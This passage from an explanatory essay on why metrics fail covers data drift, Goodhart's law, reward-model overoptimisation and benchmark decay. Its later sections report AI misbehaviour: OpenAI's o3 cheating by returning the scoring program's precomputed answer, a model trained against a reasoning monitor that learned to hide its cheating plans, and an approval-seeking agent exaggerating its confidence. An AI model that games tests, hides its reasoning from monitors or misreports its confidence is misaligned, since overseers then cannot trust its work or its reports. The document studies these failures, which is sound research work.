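- *Relationship drift*: the chance of success after a pass or a fail changes in some other way. Machine-learning researchers usually call this *concept drift*. Andrew Ng's letter *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough* gives the example of a model that predicts house prices, which goes wrong when inflation raises the price of the same house.

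| Change since the spring | Chats passed | Estimated successes | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Input drift: fewer chats pass | 300 | 380 | 380 |
| Outcome drift: successes fall to 200 | 320 | 392 | 200 |
| Relationship drift: passed chats succeed 60 percent of the time | 500 | 500 | 400 |

*Invented figures for 1,000 chats in a later month.*

The estimate stays correct under input drift, but outcome drift makes it almost twice as high as it should be, because only half of the passed chats are now successes. If the company knows that nothing else has changed, it can correct the estimate without phoning anyone. The program passed 32 percent of chats, so the share of successes is (0.32 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 20 percent. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes a similar correction for individual predictions, using Bayes' theorem, and warns that it is generally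 hard to adapt to changes in the relationship itself.

The company can't tell from the scores which kind of drift it has. The month with 300 passes had 380 successes and the month with 320 passes had 200, yet the two months look almost the same in the scores. In the month with relationship drift, the scores look exactly as they did in the spring.

For input drift to be harmless, the company must also have recorded whatever changed, such as each chat's topic in the earlier billing example. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) proposes the name "pure covariate drift" for cases where the inputs change but the relationship doesn't.

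### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes its own figures, typically two weeks late, and Google built its system to predict them sooner.

In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Google Flu Trends was predicting more than double the CDC's figure. *The Parable of Google Flu*, published in *Science* in 2014, found that the system's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and by more than 50 percent in the 2011–12 season. Even three-week-old CDC data predicted current flu levels better.

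One explanation in the paper is that the original system matched 50 million search terms to only 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to fit by chance. Searches about high school basketball, for example, rise and fall with the flu because both happen mostly in winter. The developers removed those terms, but the system was still partly detecting winter, and it missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived out of season.

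That can't explain the later overestimates, which came after Google revised the system in 2009. Many people blamed frightening news coverage, which may have led healthy people to search for flu. But the overestimates lasted two years, and the revised system had coped with earlier flu scares.

Changes to Google's own search engine are a more likely cause, according to the paper. In June 2011, Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, which could lead someone who searched for flu to search for flu treatments too. In February 2012, it reported that it was returning possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the system's errors. The long run of overestimates began two months after the first announcement, which fits this explanation well. Still, the evidence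 is circumstantial, because Google never published the system's 45 search terms and outsiders could not test the explanation directly.

One week's error predicted the next week's, so the latest CDC figures could be used to correct the estimate even if nobody knew what caused the error. This correction cut the average error by more than half. The corrected estimate was also more accurate than a projection from the CDC figures alone, so the searches still contained useful information.

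### Prediction models in hospitals

Drift can damage a medical risk model's *discrimination*, which is how well the model ranks patients by risk, as measured by the AUC. It can also damage *calibration*, which is how closely predicted risks match actual rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 percent of the patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent become ill.

A model's calibration often worsens before its AUC does. *Validation is not enough* (2026) followed several clinical AI systems after hospitals began using them, and found that calibration drifted substantially while the AUC stayed acceptable for long periods. A hospital that monitors only the AUC would miss this drift. If its doctors treat everyone above a fixed level of predicted risk, they might treat far too many patients, or too few.

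The size of the loss varies a lot. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated several years of use on real data. The average gap between predicted and actual admission rates was 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5.2 points with none, a noticeable but moderate loss. In Hong Kong, *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models on patients from 2018. A model trained on data from 2008 had an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for one trained on data from 2017. The older model ranked patients almost as well even though its training data was ten years old, but this comparison doesn't cover calibration.

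*Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* found much faster decay. Models trained on an early phase of the centre's operation, using only basic features, had AUCs between 0.32 and 0.38 in a later phase. That is worse than guessing, so the callers they ranked as more likely to hang up tended to hang up less often. Between the two phases, staff had become more skilled and managers had changed the staffing. Models trained on later data had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.77.

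A plausible reason for the difference is that death in intensive care depends heavily on the body, which works much as it did ten years ago, whereas whether callers hang up depends on how long they wait. *Validation is not enough* offers some support for this, finding that signs of changed working practices, such as more missing data or later data entry, were more closely associated with lost calibration than changes in the patients were. A hospital should therefore probably recheck a model after changing its software or procedures, even if its patients are the same.

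Individual risk factors can drift without the whole model needing to be replaced. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examined intensive-care records from Silesia, Poland, from 2010 to 2020. After adjustment, 15 of 37 associations with death differed significantly between the earlier and later years. But the changes partly offset one another, and a model built on the earlier data still ranked later patients well by risk. Its main fault was predicting too many deaths. The study's term for this is *level drift*, and re-estimating the baseline risk alone can correct it. In *structural drift*, the weights of the risk factors are also wrong, so the model needs refitting.

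### Translation scores and better translators

A metric can also become less reliable because the systems it scores improve. BLEU, introduced in 2002, scores a machine translation by how many words and short phrases it shares with a human translation of the same text. WMT, an annual machine translation conference, compares such metrics with human ratings.

In 2019, BLEU seemed to be failing on the best systems. *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Wei et al., 2019) reported that BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.97 across all the English-to-German systems, but below 0.5 among the best ten and negative among the best four.

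Part of this drop would occur even if BLEU worked equally well at every level of quality. If a metric equals true quality plus a random error, its correlation with quality is

σ / √(σ² + e²),

where σ is the spread of quality among the systems and e is the typical size of the error. With a spread of 10 points and an error of 5, the correlation is 0.89. Among the best systems the spread may be only 3 points, and the correlation falls to 0.51 although the error is the same.

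Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed the 2019 data and found that a few very bad systems had inflated the overall correlation. Removing two such outliers lowered BLEU's correlation for English to German from 0.97 to 0.81. Correlations among only four systems were very unstable. For German to English, BLEU's ranking matched the human ranking exactly for the systems ranked second to fifth but reversed it for the top four. Mathur and colleagues also found that, in groups of equal size, metrics did not consistently do worse on better systems.

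So the 2019 results are good evidence that BLEU was a poor way to choose between two strong systems, which is what researchers mostly used it for, but weak evidence that it had aged. BLEU's earlier history is a better example of ageing. Mathur and colleagues note that its correlation with human ratings was low in most years from 2006 to 2012, possibly because some strong systems of that period used hand-written rules and tended to get low BLEU scores. As those systems disappeared, the same BLEU score would have come to mean something different.

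By 2024, much better metrics were available. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) gave BLEU an average agreement score of 0.589, near the bottom of the table, and the best metric 0.725. The leading metrics were neural networks trained on human ratings, and they still worked well on translations by large language models. The human ratings also had to improve, because those from casual online workers had become too unreliable to tell good translations apart. The organisers therefore mostly used professional translators, who marked individual errors.

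### Whether judge models keep up

The same problem affects language models that grade other models, since the models they grade improve every few months. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each model's own answers to mark the others, and found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. Suppose a judge is right on 80 percent of questions and marks a model that is right on 95 percent. They can agree on a correct answer at most 80 percent of the time and on a wrong one at most 5 percent, so the better model can't score above 85 percent. If the company keeps the same judge while its chatbot improves, the scores will understate the improvement.

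In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained small models as judges to choose the correct answer from a pair. They trained the judges on answers by older, weaker models, then tested them on answers by newer, stronger ones. On difficult maths problems that the judges hadn't seen, accuracy was between 0.9 and 6.2 percentage points lower on the newer answers. On a broader set of multiple-choice questions, the drop was at most 1.8 points.

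These drops somewhat overstate the ageing, because the newer maths answers were probably harder for any model to judge. The same models with no training as judges also did worse on them, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. The benefit of retraining is a cleaner measure of the ageing. Judges trained on the newer answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on them than judges trained on the older answers.

A new kind of model can cause a larger failure. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) asked judges to compare models' correct solutions to easy problems and used the results to predict how well the models would do on hard ones. For recent models, the predictions had about a fifth of the error of guessing the previous generation's average. But judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and work through a problem at length before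 answering. In four of ten past tests in maths and science, the method did no better than guessing that average.

Judges that improve along with the models they grade seem to keep up, at least on questions with clear answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol graded four leading models on how completely they recalled facts. It agreed with human graders on 90 to 93 percent of answers and ranked the models in the same order, though it scored all four too high, by 1.4 points on average. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested whether judges change their verdict when the two answers swap places. Most judges did this more often on a harder benchmark, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did it less often. Neither study followed one judge over time, so they support replacing judges regularly rather than relying on a good one indefinitely.

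Replacing a judge makes old and new scores hard to compare, since a rise might come from the new judge. The company can avoid this by regrading its old transcripts with the new judge. Singh and colleagues found this fairly safe, because judges trained on newer answers lost little or no accuracy on older ones.

### Dated audits and control charts

The basic remedy for drift is to repeat the audit sample and record the date of every case. The company should compare recent outcomes with older ones before pooling them. Otherwise, a large old sample will hide a change in the small new one.

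A *control chart*, a tool from factory quality control, helps a company decide when a change is too large to be chance. Suppose 80 percent of passed chats were successes in the spring, and the company now phones 100 randomly chosen customers with passed chats each month. The monthly success rate has a standard error of 4 points. The chart's limits are three standard errors either side of 80 percent, at 68 and 92. If the company investigates only when a month falls outside these limits, false alarms will be decades apart on average.

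If the true figure drops to 60 percent, the company will very probably notice in the first month. If it drops only to 75 percent, the chart will take nearly two years on average to show the change, though with 400 calls a month it would take about three months. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) surveys automatic detectors that also look for changes in a model's performance.

The chart has to show the success rate among passed chats, and a second chart has to show it among failed ones. A chart of the pass rate alone takes less work, but it would have stayed flat in the relationship drift example above. The company should also keep a fixed set of old transcripts and regrade them periodically. If their grades change, the scoring program has changed, perhaps because its supplier updated it.

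Once the company has new audit results, it can use them in the estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this with a judge's rates of correct and mistaken passes, which were 80 and 20 percent in the example. These rates can drift too, so updating them requires fresh human grades.

### Outcomes that arrive late

An audit can reveal drift only after the outcome is known. The chatbot company has to wait two weeks, but a hospital that predicts death within a year has to wait at least a year.

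Suppose better treatment lowers the true risk at a given score by 2 percentage points a year, and outcomes take a year to observe. The hospital recalibrates its model on the latest full year of patients with known outcomes. Those patients arrived 18 months ago on average, so the recalibrated model overestimates current risk by 3 points. Using only the latest month of complete outcomes reduces the error to about 2.1 points. However often the hospital recalibrates, it can't get the error below 2 points unless it also assumes that the trend will continue.

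Using only the outcomes that have arrived so far can be badly misleading. If 8 of 100 patients have died within three months of admission, the hospital can't yet conclude that their one-year risk is 8 percent, because more may die later. It can compare them with earlier patients at the same point. If 12 in 100 of the earlier patients had died by then, the risk has probably fallen. This comparison treats early deaths as a proxy for later ones, so it will fail if a new treatment only postpones deaths.

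Changes in the inputs can give an even earlier warning. In *Validation is not enough*, problems such as missing data often appeared before calibration got worse. Such a warning is a reason to audit sooner, but its absence doesn't prove that the relationship has held.

### When recalibrating too often does harm

Frequent updates can help. In the simulation of the children's emergency department, weekly retraining gave better-calibrated predictions than no retraining. But each update also adds random error from the latest sample, and if the relationship is stable, it adds only that error.

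Suppose that each month the company phones 50 customers whose chats passed. An estimate of the success rate from the latest month alone has a standard error of 5.7 points, compared with 1.6 points for an estimate from the last twelve months. The twelve-month estimate lags by about six months, so it misses half of a year's change. Counting both sampling error and lag, the latest month is more accurate only if the success rate changes by more than about 11 points a year. If the change is slower, the company would do better to keep the twelve-month average, perhaps with more weight on recent months.

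One alternative is to recalibrate only when monitoring shows a problem. *Emerging algorithmic bias* applied this rule to three clinical models from 2014 to 2023. The model for deaths needed two recalibrations, the pneumonia model four and the readmissions model six. The updates stabilised calibration for deaths and pneumonia but didn't restore accuracy. For readmissions, they restored both calibration and accuracy. Simple recalibration rescales a model's predictions without changing how it ranks patients, so a model that no longer ranks them well needs retraining.

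The relationship can also change with the seasons. The pneumonia model's accuracy varied over the year even though its developers had allowed it to use the month of surgery. If outcomes take six months to arrive, a hospital that always recalibrates on its latest data will apply winter's relationship in summer, and vice versa. It should use whole years of data, or compare each month with the same month a year earlier.

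Recalibration can also undo a model's success. Patients who are saved because of a warning will look like false alarms in the records, as in a sepsis test where doctors see the alerts. A hospital that recalibrates on those records will lower the predicted risks, and doctors may then stop giving the treatment that kept the patients alive. To avoid this, the hospital has to record who was treated because of a warning and estimate what would have happened to them without treatment.

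## Third cause: the relationship changes because the metric is a target

In many cases, people gain something from a higher number, and their efforts to raise it can change what it means. This differs from the Google flu case, where the people searching for symptoms weren't trying to mislead Google. Discussions of this problem usually start with Goodhart's 1975 remark, but the events behind it fit Goodhart's law less neatly than most retellings suggest.

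### The money supply in Britain

In 1970, economists at the Bank of England, including Goodhart, reported that Britain's money supply had a fairly stable relationship with incomes and interest rates. If they were right, the Bank could use interest rates to control the money supply, and the money supply to control inflation.

One measure of the money supply, *M1*, was cash plus bank deposits that people could withdraw at once. Another, *M3*, also included savings deposits, most of which paid interest. In March 1972, officials set a target of 20 percent growth in M3 for the coming financial year. Needham reports in *The 1981 Budget* that it grew by 27 percent. By the summer of 1975, inflation had passed 25 percent.

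Accounts differ about which measure inspired the law. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) gives *sterling M3*, which leaves out deposits in foreign currencies, as the prime example. But the government set its first target for sterling M3 in December 1976, the year after Goodhart's remark. Needham traces the remark to the failure to control M3 after 1971, which fits the dates. Goodhart's own account in *Goodhart’s law* names no measure, but says that by 1975 such relationships had broken down in many countries, most severely for whichever measure the central bank had chosen as its target.

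The Bank's figures seem to support this. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), Hacche compared the predictions of equations fitted to data up to autumn 1971 with actual growth over the next ten quarters. M3 grew significantly faster than predicted in eight of them, and M1 in only two.

The target was probably not the main reason that M3, the targeted measure, failed while M1 held up. Officials never published the target, so banks and companies could hardly have been responding to it. Hacche blames the banking reforms of 1971, as does Goodhart (2014) in *Competition and Credit Control*. Before the reforms, the large banks had jointly fixed their interest rates and the government had capped their lending. Afterwards the banks competed for deposits, and the gap between their lending and deposit rates narrowed. At times a company could even make money by borrowing from one bank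 and depositing the loan in another, which raised M3 without adding to spending. M1 was mostly unaffected because it contained few interest-bearing deposits.

Attempts at control did make things worse. To restrain lending, the Bank required banks to place "special deposits" with it, and Goodhart writes that this narrowed the gap further. An official note from 1973 attributed perhaps a third of one half-year's forecasting error to companies' round trips. In February 1971, Goodhart had warned colleagues that M3 would mislead them after the reforms and advised them to concentrate on M1, but the Bank softened this advice before sending it to the Treasury.

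Sterling M3 did no better, even though its targets were public. The Bank of England's *Financial change and broad money* reports that by October 1986 the government had met only two of its last six annual targets, one of them after raising the range. The Bank's governor asked whether Britain should drop the target, and again mainly blamed deregulation and competition between lenders. Britain's experience is therefore good evidence that a relationship can fail soon after a government starts to rely on it, but weaker evidence that relying on it caused the failure.

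The economist Robert Lucas made a more general argument in 1976, now called the *Lucas critique*. Suppose unemployment has been low in years of unexpectedly high inflation, because firms mistook a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own goods and hired more people. A government might then try to keep unemployment low by keeping inflation high. But firms would come to expect the inflation and stop hiring in response to it, so the relationship would disappear. Lucas concluded that economists can't predict the effects of a new policy from relationships observed under the old one. They need a model of how people form expectations and make decisions. Goodhart concedes that his law lacks this kind of analysis, but considers it somewhat more general. Officials who have announced a target may also change their own behaviour, or overlook manipulation, so that they can claim success.

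### Predictions that change the data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem for machine-learning models. A prediction is *performative* if using it changes the data it is meant to predict.

A navigation app might predict how long it will take to cross a bridge. When it predicts a long delay, some drivers go another way, so the crossing is quicker. Suppose the crossing takes 60 minutes minus half the predicted time. If the app predicts 20 minutes, the crossing takes 50. Its developers retrain it on that result, so it predicts 50, and the crossing takes 35. Further rounds give 42.5 and 38.75 minutes, and the times eventually settle at 40, where the prediction matches the actual time.

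A prediction of 40 is a *stable point*, meaning the model is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Let D(θ) be the data produced by using a model with parameters θ. Then θ* is stable if no other parameters have a lower average loss on D(θ*).

Retraining doesn't always reach a stable point. If drivers react more strongly, so that the crossing takes 88 minutes minus 1.2 times the prediction, 40 is still stable. But a first prediction of 30 leads to crossings of 52, 25.6 and 57.3 minutes, further from 40 each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

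ε < γ / β,

where ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β is how fast the slope of the loss can change. The loss must curve upwards everywhere for γ to exist. With squared error in the bridge example, γ/β is 1, so the condition is that each extra minute of predicted time changes the actual time by less than a minute.

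A stable point can still be a bad outcome. If a bank predicts that people in some district will default on their loans, charges them more, and the higher charges make them default, the bank's predictions are accurate and retraining won't change those predictions.

The chatbot company could end up in a similar position. Suppose its developers pad replies because the scoring program rewards length, and the company re-estimates the relationship between scores and solved problems after every new version. If this process settles, the company will again know that a score of 8 means, say, a 50 percent chance that the problem was solved, but the replies will still be padded.

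When the distortion is predictable, a decision-maker may be able to allow for it in advance. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses an AI agent that reports how likely an action is to succeed and needs approval to take it. A scoring rule penalises inaccurate reports, but the agent also benefits from approval, so it has a reason to exaggerate.

Suppose the overseer wants to approve only actions with at least a 70 percent chance of success. The penalty is the squared difference between the agent's report and its true belief, and approval is worth 0.04 on the same scale. If the overseer approves reports of 0.7 or more, agents with beliefs between 0.5 and 0.7 will claim 0.7. If it raises the threshold to 0.9, an agent that believes 0.7 loses 0.2² = 0.04 by claiming 0.9, which is exactly what approval is worth. Agents with higher beliefs gain by reporting at least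 0.9 and agents with lower beliefs don't, so the overseer approves exactly the right actions even though many reports are false.

This works only if the overseer knows how much approval is worth to the agent. If approval were worth more than 0.09 here, some agents with beliefs below 0.7 would gain by claiming certainty, and no threshold would separate the two groups. The theorem also assumes a perfectly calculating agent, which real models may not resemble.

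### Over-optimising a learned reward

Training a language model against a reward model puts far more pressure on the metric than a few developers adjusting their product by hand. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised language models against these proxies, and tracked how the large model scored the results.

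They tried two methods. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In *reinforcement learning*, training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For both, they measured optimisation pressure by d, the square root of the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the starting model.

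The proxy's score kept rising with d, while the true reward rose and then fell. Simple formulas fitted the curves well, with constants a and b that depend on the method and the reward model. Each formula peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is a − 2b·d for best-of-n and a − b − b·log d for reinforcement learning.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·log d) |
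| Peak at | d = a/(2b) | d = e^(a/b − 1) |
| Height of the peak | a²/(4b) | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
| Back at the starting level | d = a/b | d = e^(a/b) |

For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = 2. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes when the proxy chooses among about 147 answers. The gain disappears only when the proxy chooses among about 24 million, and few people using best-of-n will go that far. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because a developer can keep training. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, its gain peaks at d = 2.7 and is gone by d = 7.4.

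Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models, and reward models trained on more comparisons, let the trained model reach a higher true reward. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep a model close to its starting point. This penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and it didn't improve the true reward at a given distance from the starting point. The results date from 2022 and relied on an artificial judge, so the general shape of the curves is more useful today than any particular constant.

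### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this pattern with geometry. They describe each strategy by how often it takes each action in each situation. With these frequencies as coordinates, each strategy is a point, and the possible strategies fill a region with flat sides. Both the true reward and the proxy are weighted sums of the frequencies, so each rises steadily in a single direction. If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving straight towards a higher proxy raises both. When the optimiser reaches a side of the region, it has to move along that side, which may lower the true reward.

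In a simplified example, a summary varies only in its number of relevant facts, up to ten, and filler sentences, up to 15. Its true value to readers and the proxy both increase by two points for each fact, but each filler sentence subtracts one point from the true value and adds one to the proxy. Steepest ascent on the proxy adds two facts for every filler sentence. When the facts run out, the summary has five filler sentences and a true value of 15. After that, only more filler can raise the proxy, which climbs from 25 to 35 while the true value falls to 5.

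Karwowski and colleagues tested random pairs of true and proxy rewards in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward fell at some point as optimisation pressure on the proxy increased. They reasonably call this common, but in the other four fifths or so, even full optimisation of the proxy never lowered the true reward.

They also derive a rule for stopping before the true reward drops. It requires knowing the largest possible angle θ between the two rewards, and it stops optimisation once the proxy's gain per step falls below sin θ times its unconstrained rate. In the example, the angle is 53 degrees and the rule stops the optimiser as soon as the facts run out. The rule prevented every drop in true reward in the experiments. But because it has to be safe for every true reward that the angle allows, it usually stops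 too soon, which lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

### Recent measurements

In 2025, METR looked for attempts by OpenAI's o3 model to cheat on tests, a behavior researchers call *reward hacking*. It found them in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a set of mostly software tasks. A likely reason is that the model could read the scoring code in the research tasks. In one task that asked for a faster program, the model found the answer the scoring program had already calculated and returned it.

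Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tracked a proxy and the true reward while training Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to answer yes-or-no legal questions. The model's reward depended only on the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the answer. On 320 new questions, its accuracy fell from 50 percent to 7.2 percent, mainly because the share of replies with a clear yes or no fell from 90 percent to 10.9 percent. The clear answers it did give were right 66 percent of the time, up from 56 percent before training, but there were only about 35 of them.

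During training, the proxy rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. Its correlation with the true reward, calculated over a moving window, stayed close to zero more or less throughout and ended at −0.02. Sahoo and Shenk interpret this as a sign of Goodhart's law, but there was never much of a relationship for training to weaken. The study is at least as good an example of the first cause, in which the proxy leaves out the outcome from the start.

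The true reward was also a poor measure of the damage. It gave 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. The model scored about 0.10 before training (50 percent right minus 40 percent wrong) and about 0.04 afterwards, a small drop even though its accuracy collapsed.

The limit on reply length may also explain the collapse. Replies could be at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the model had to put its answer at the end, so many answers may have been cut off as replies grew to fill the limit. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge this possibility, which they could have tested easily by asking for the answer first. They also acknowledge that they trained the model only once.

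### How benchmarks decay

A public benchmark is a target for developers who want to score well on it. The most direct damage comes from contamination, when models memorise leaked answers during training. Suppose a model can solve a share p of the questions without having seen the answers, and has memorised the answers to a random share c. Its score is then c + (1 − c)p. If c is 20 percent, a model that can solve 40 percent of the questions scores 52, and one that can solve 80 percent scores 84. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 32 because the weaker model would have failed more of the memorised questions. Contamination therefore makes models harder to tell apart by their scores, even when they have all memorised the same share of answers.

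Scores can also lose meaning without a leak, if developers learn to satisfy the scoring rule. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) examined a leaderboard for systems that answer questions and pick out the sentences that support their answers. The leaderboard scores these choices by comparing them with ones made by people. They asked online workers to rate the output of ten of the systems and found that the official scores correlated poorly with the ratings. The scores also became less informative the more the field used them. They describe this as initial evidence, and it comes from a single leaderboard.

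Leaderboards based on human votes don't rely on fixed answers, but developers can tune a model to voters' preferences. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, visitors compare two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had optimised for conversation ranked second. The publicly released version later ranked 32nd.

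*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers at Cohere and several universities, studied about two million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models. It found that a few companies could test many private versions and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the highest of several scores selects partly for luck. Companies with many models on the site also received more of its data. By the study's estimate, OpenAI got 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with openly available parameters got 29.7 percent combined.

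When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the study contained factual errors. It said that it had published its policy on private testing a year earlier, that any developer could submit models, and that testing several versions helps developers find the one people like best. It also pointed out that ArenaHard uses a language model as a judge, so the large gain doesn't show how much a model would rise in the real Arena. This last objection is good, but the reply on private testing is less convincing. Letting every developer submit models doesn't make the published scores comparable if one company picks the best of 27 versions and another submits only one.

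### Leaked answers and faulty tests in coding benchmarks

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. It gave two reasons, which have different effects on scores.

One was faulty tests. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Most often, the tests were too strict, for example requiring a function name that the description never mentioned. Others tested for features the description hadn't asked for. The 59.4 percent rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked problems that a model struggled with. But the 82 faulty problems are 16.4 percent of all 500, so a programmer working only from the descriptions might not get much above 84 percent.

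The other reason was contamination. The problems come from public software projects, whose fixes are also public. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions from memory.

Overly strict tests lower the scores of all models that haven't seen the answers, and do so from the start, whereas leaked answers raise scores more over time. Rewriting the faulty tests wouldn't remove leaked answers from training data, and new problems can have faulty tests too. The two faults also reinforce each other, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the function name a test requires, while an equally good model that hasn't will fail. Later progress on such a benchmark may therefore largely reflect memorization.

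OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4 percent of the benchmark) to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and found 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

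Besides strict tests and incomplete descriptions, the audit found misleading descriptions and tests that checked too little. Tests that check too little raise scores because incomplete solutions can pass. If 27 to 34 percent of tasks are broken and the best model passes 80.3 percent, then at least 8 to 14 percent of all tasks must be both broken and passed. This audit covered only faulty tasks, so it doesn't show how many answers have leaked. Neither audit addresses the readability that METR's maintainers looked for.

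### Remedies and what they cost

Keeping a test private prevents most leaks, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the test for faults like those in SWE-bench Verified. The questions still reach a developer whenever somebody tests a model on that developer's servers. Writing new questions avoids relying on secrecy but is slow. At FrontierCode's 40 hours per task, a hundred new tasks would take one person about two years. Scores on the old and new questions also aren't comparable unless somebody runs the old models on the new questions.

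Random audits cost less than checking every case. To deter cheating, the penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of being caught, so if a company audits 5 percent of cases, the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain. This works for a supplier who could lose a contract. A model in training doesn't weigh penalties this way, but its developers can ask people to judge a random sample of its latest answers and retrain the reward model on those judgments. They have to keep paying for these judgments throughout training because each new version of the model may exploit a new weakness in the reward model.

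Stopping early takes no extra work in itself, but the developer has to decide when to stop. Karwowski and colleagues' rule requires a bound on how wrong the proxy is. A developer without one can do what Neth proposes and stop when regular audits show the outcome getting worse. Both approaches give up some improvement that a better proxy would have allowed.

Adding measures helps if they have different weaknesses. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect when answers looked impressive regardless of whether they were correct. The score depended almost entirely on length, which the reward also encouraged, so after training it was close to its maximum for nearly every answer and no longer distinguished good answers from bad. Even an independent measure can fail once it becomes a target. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI used a second model to check a model's written reasoning for plans to cheat,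 and it detected many of them. When they also trained the first model to avoid being caught, it learned to cheat without writing down its plans. At least one measure should therefore stay out of training and bonuses, even though using it as a target might have improved results.

Leaderboards can limit how many versions each developer may submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends a publicly stated limit on the number of private versions and a ban on withdrawing results. A limit would also affect honest developers, who would learn less about their models, and a company could try to get around it by submitting through a partner.

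### Targets that worked

Targets often improve what they are supposed to improve. In the early 2000s, the English health service set maximum waiting times for hospital treatment, and managers who missed them risked losing their jobs. Propper and colleagues (2010) compared England with Scotland, which didn't adopt the same regime. They found that waiting times fell in England, with no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored care or that patients left hospital in worse health. This is strong evidence against the idea that every measure fails once it becomes a target.

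Some AI benchmarks have held up well too. Researchers at Scale AI wrote new school maths problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular public benchmark, to find out whether models had memorised the originals. Several families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. But the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets, so their high scores had come mostly from being able to do the maths.

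British monetary policy also improved after the government began to target inflation itself in 1992. For the next fifteen years, inflation stayed fairly close to the target. Inflation fell in many other countries too, so the new target can't explain all of the improvement. But a central bank that targets inflation no longer depends on a stable relationship between inflation and M3.

In these cases, the easiest way to improve the number was to improve the outcome, or the number was already very close to the outcome. A hospital can shorten its waiting list by treating people sooner, and patients may notice if it falsifies its records instead. The chatbot company's score is a riskier target because padding is the easier way to raise it.

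## Other classifications of Goodhart failures, and what the three causes leave out

The best-known classification of failing proxies comes from an online post by Scott Garrabrant, which described four types. Manheim and Garrabrant later defined them more formally. Three of the four match the causes above fairly well, but one of those three includes errors that come purely from chance, which don't match any of the causes.

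### Garrabrant's four types

Suppose a basketball coach picks players by height, which does tend to go with skill.

- *Regressional*: the tallest applicant is probably good but probably isn't the best, because height is only part of what makes a good player. Choosing the highest value of a proxy also selects for whatever separates the proxy from the goal.
- *Extremal*: the relationship may be different at extreme values. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 2.72 metres tall and needed leg braces to walk.
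- *Causal*: the coach gives everyone high-heeled shoes, which makes the players taller but no better.
- *Adversarial*: players find out what the coach wants and puff up their hair before the measurement.

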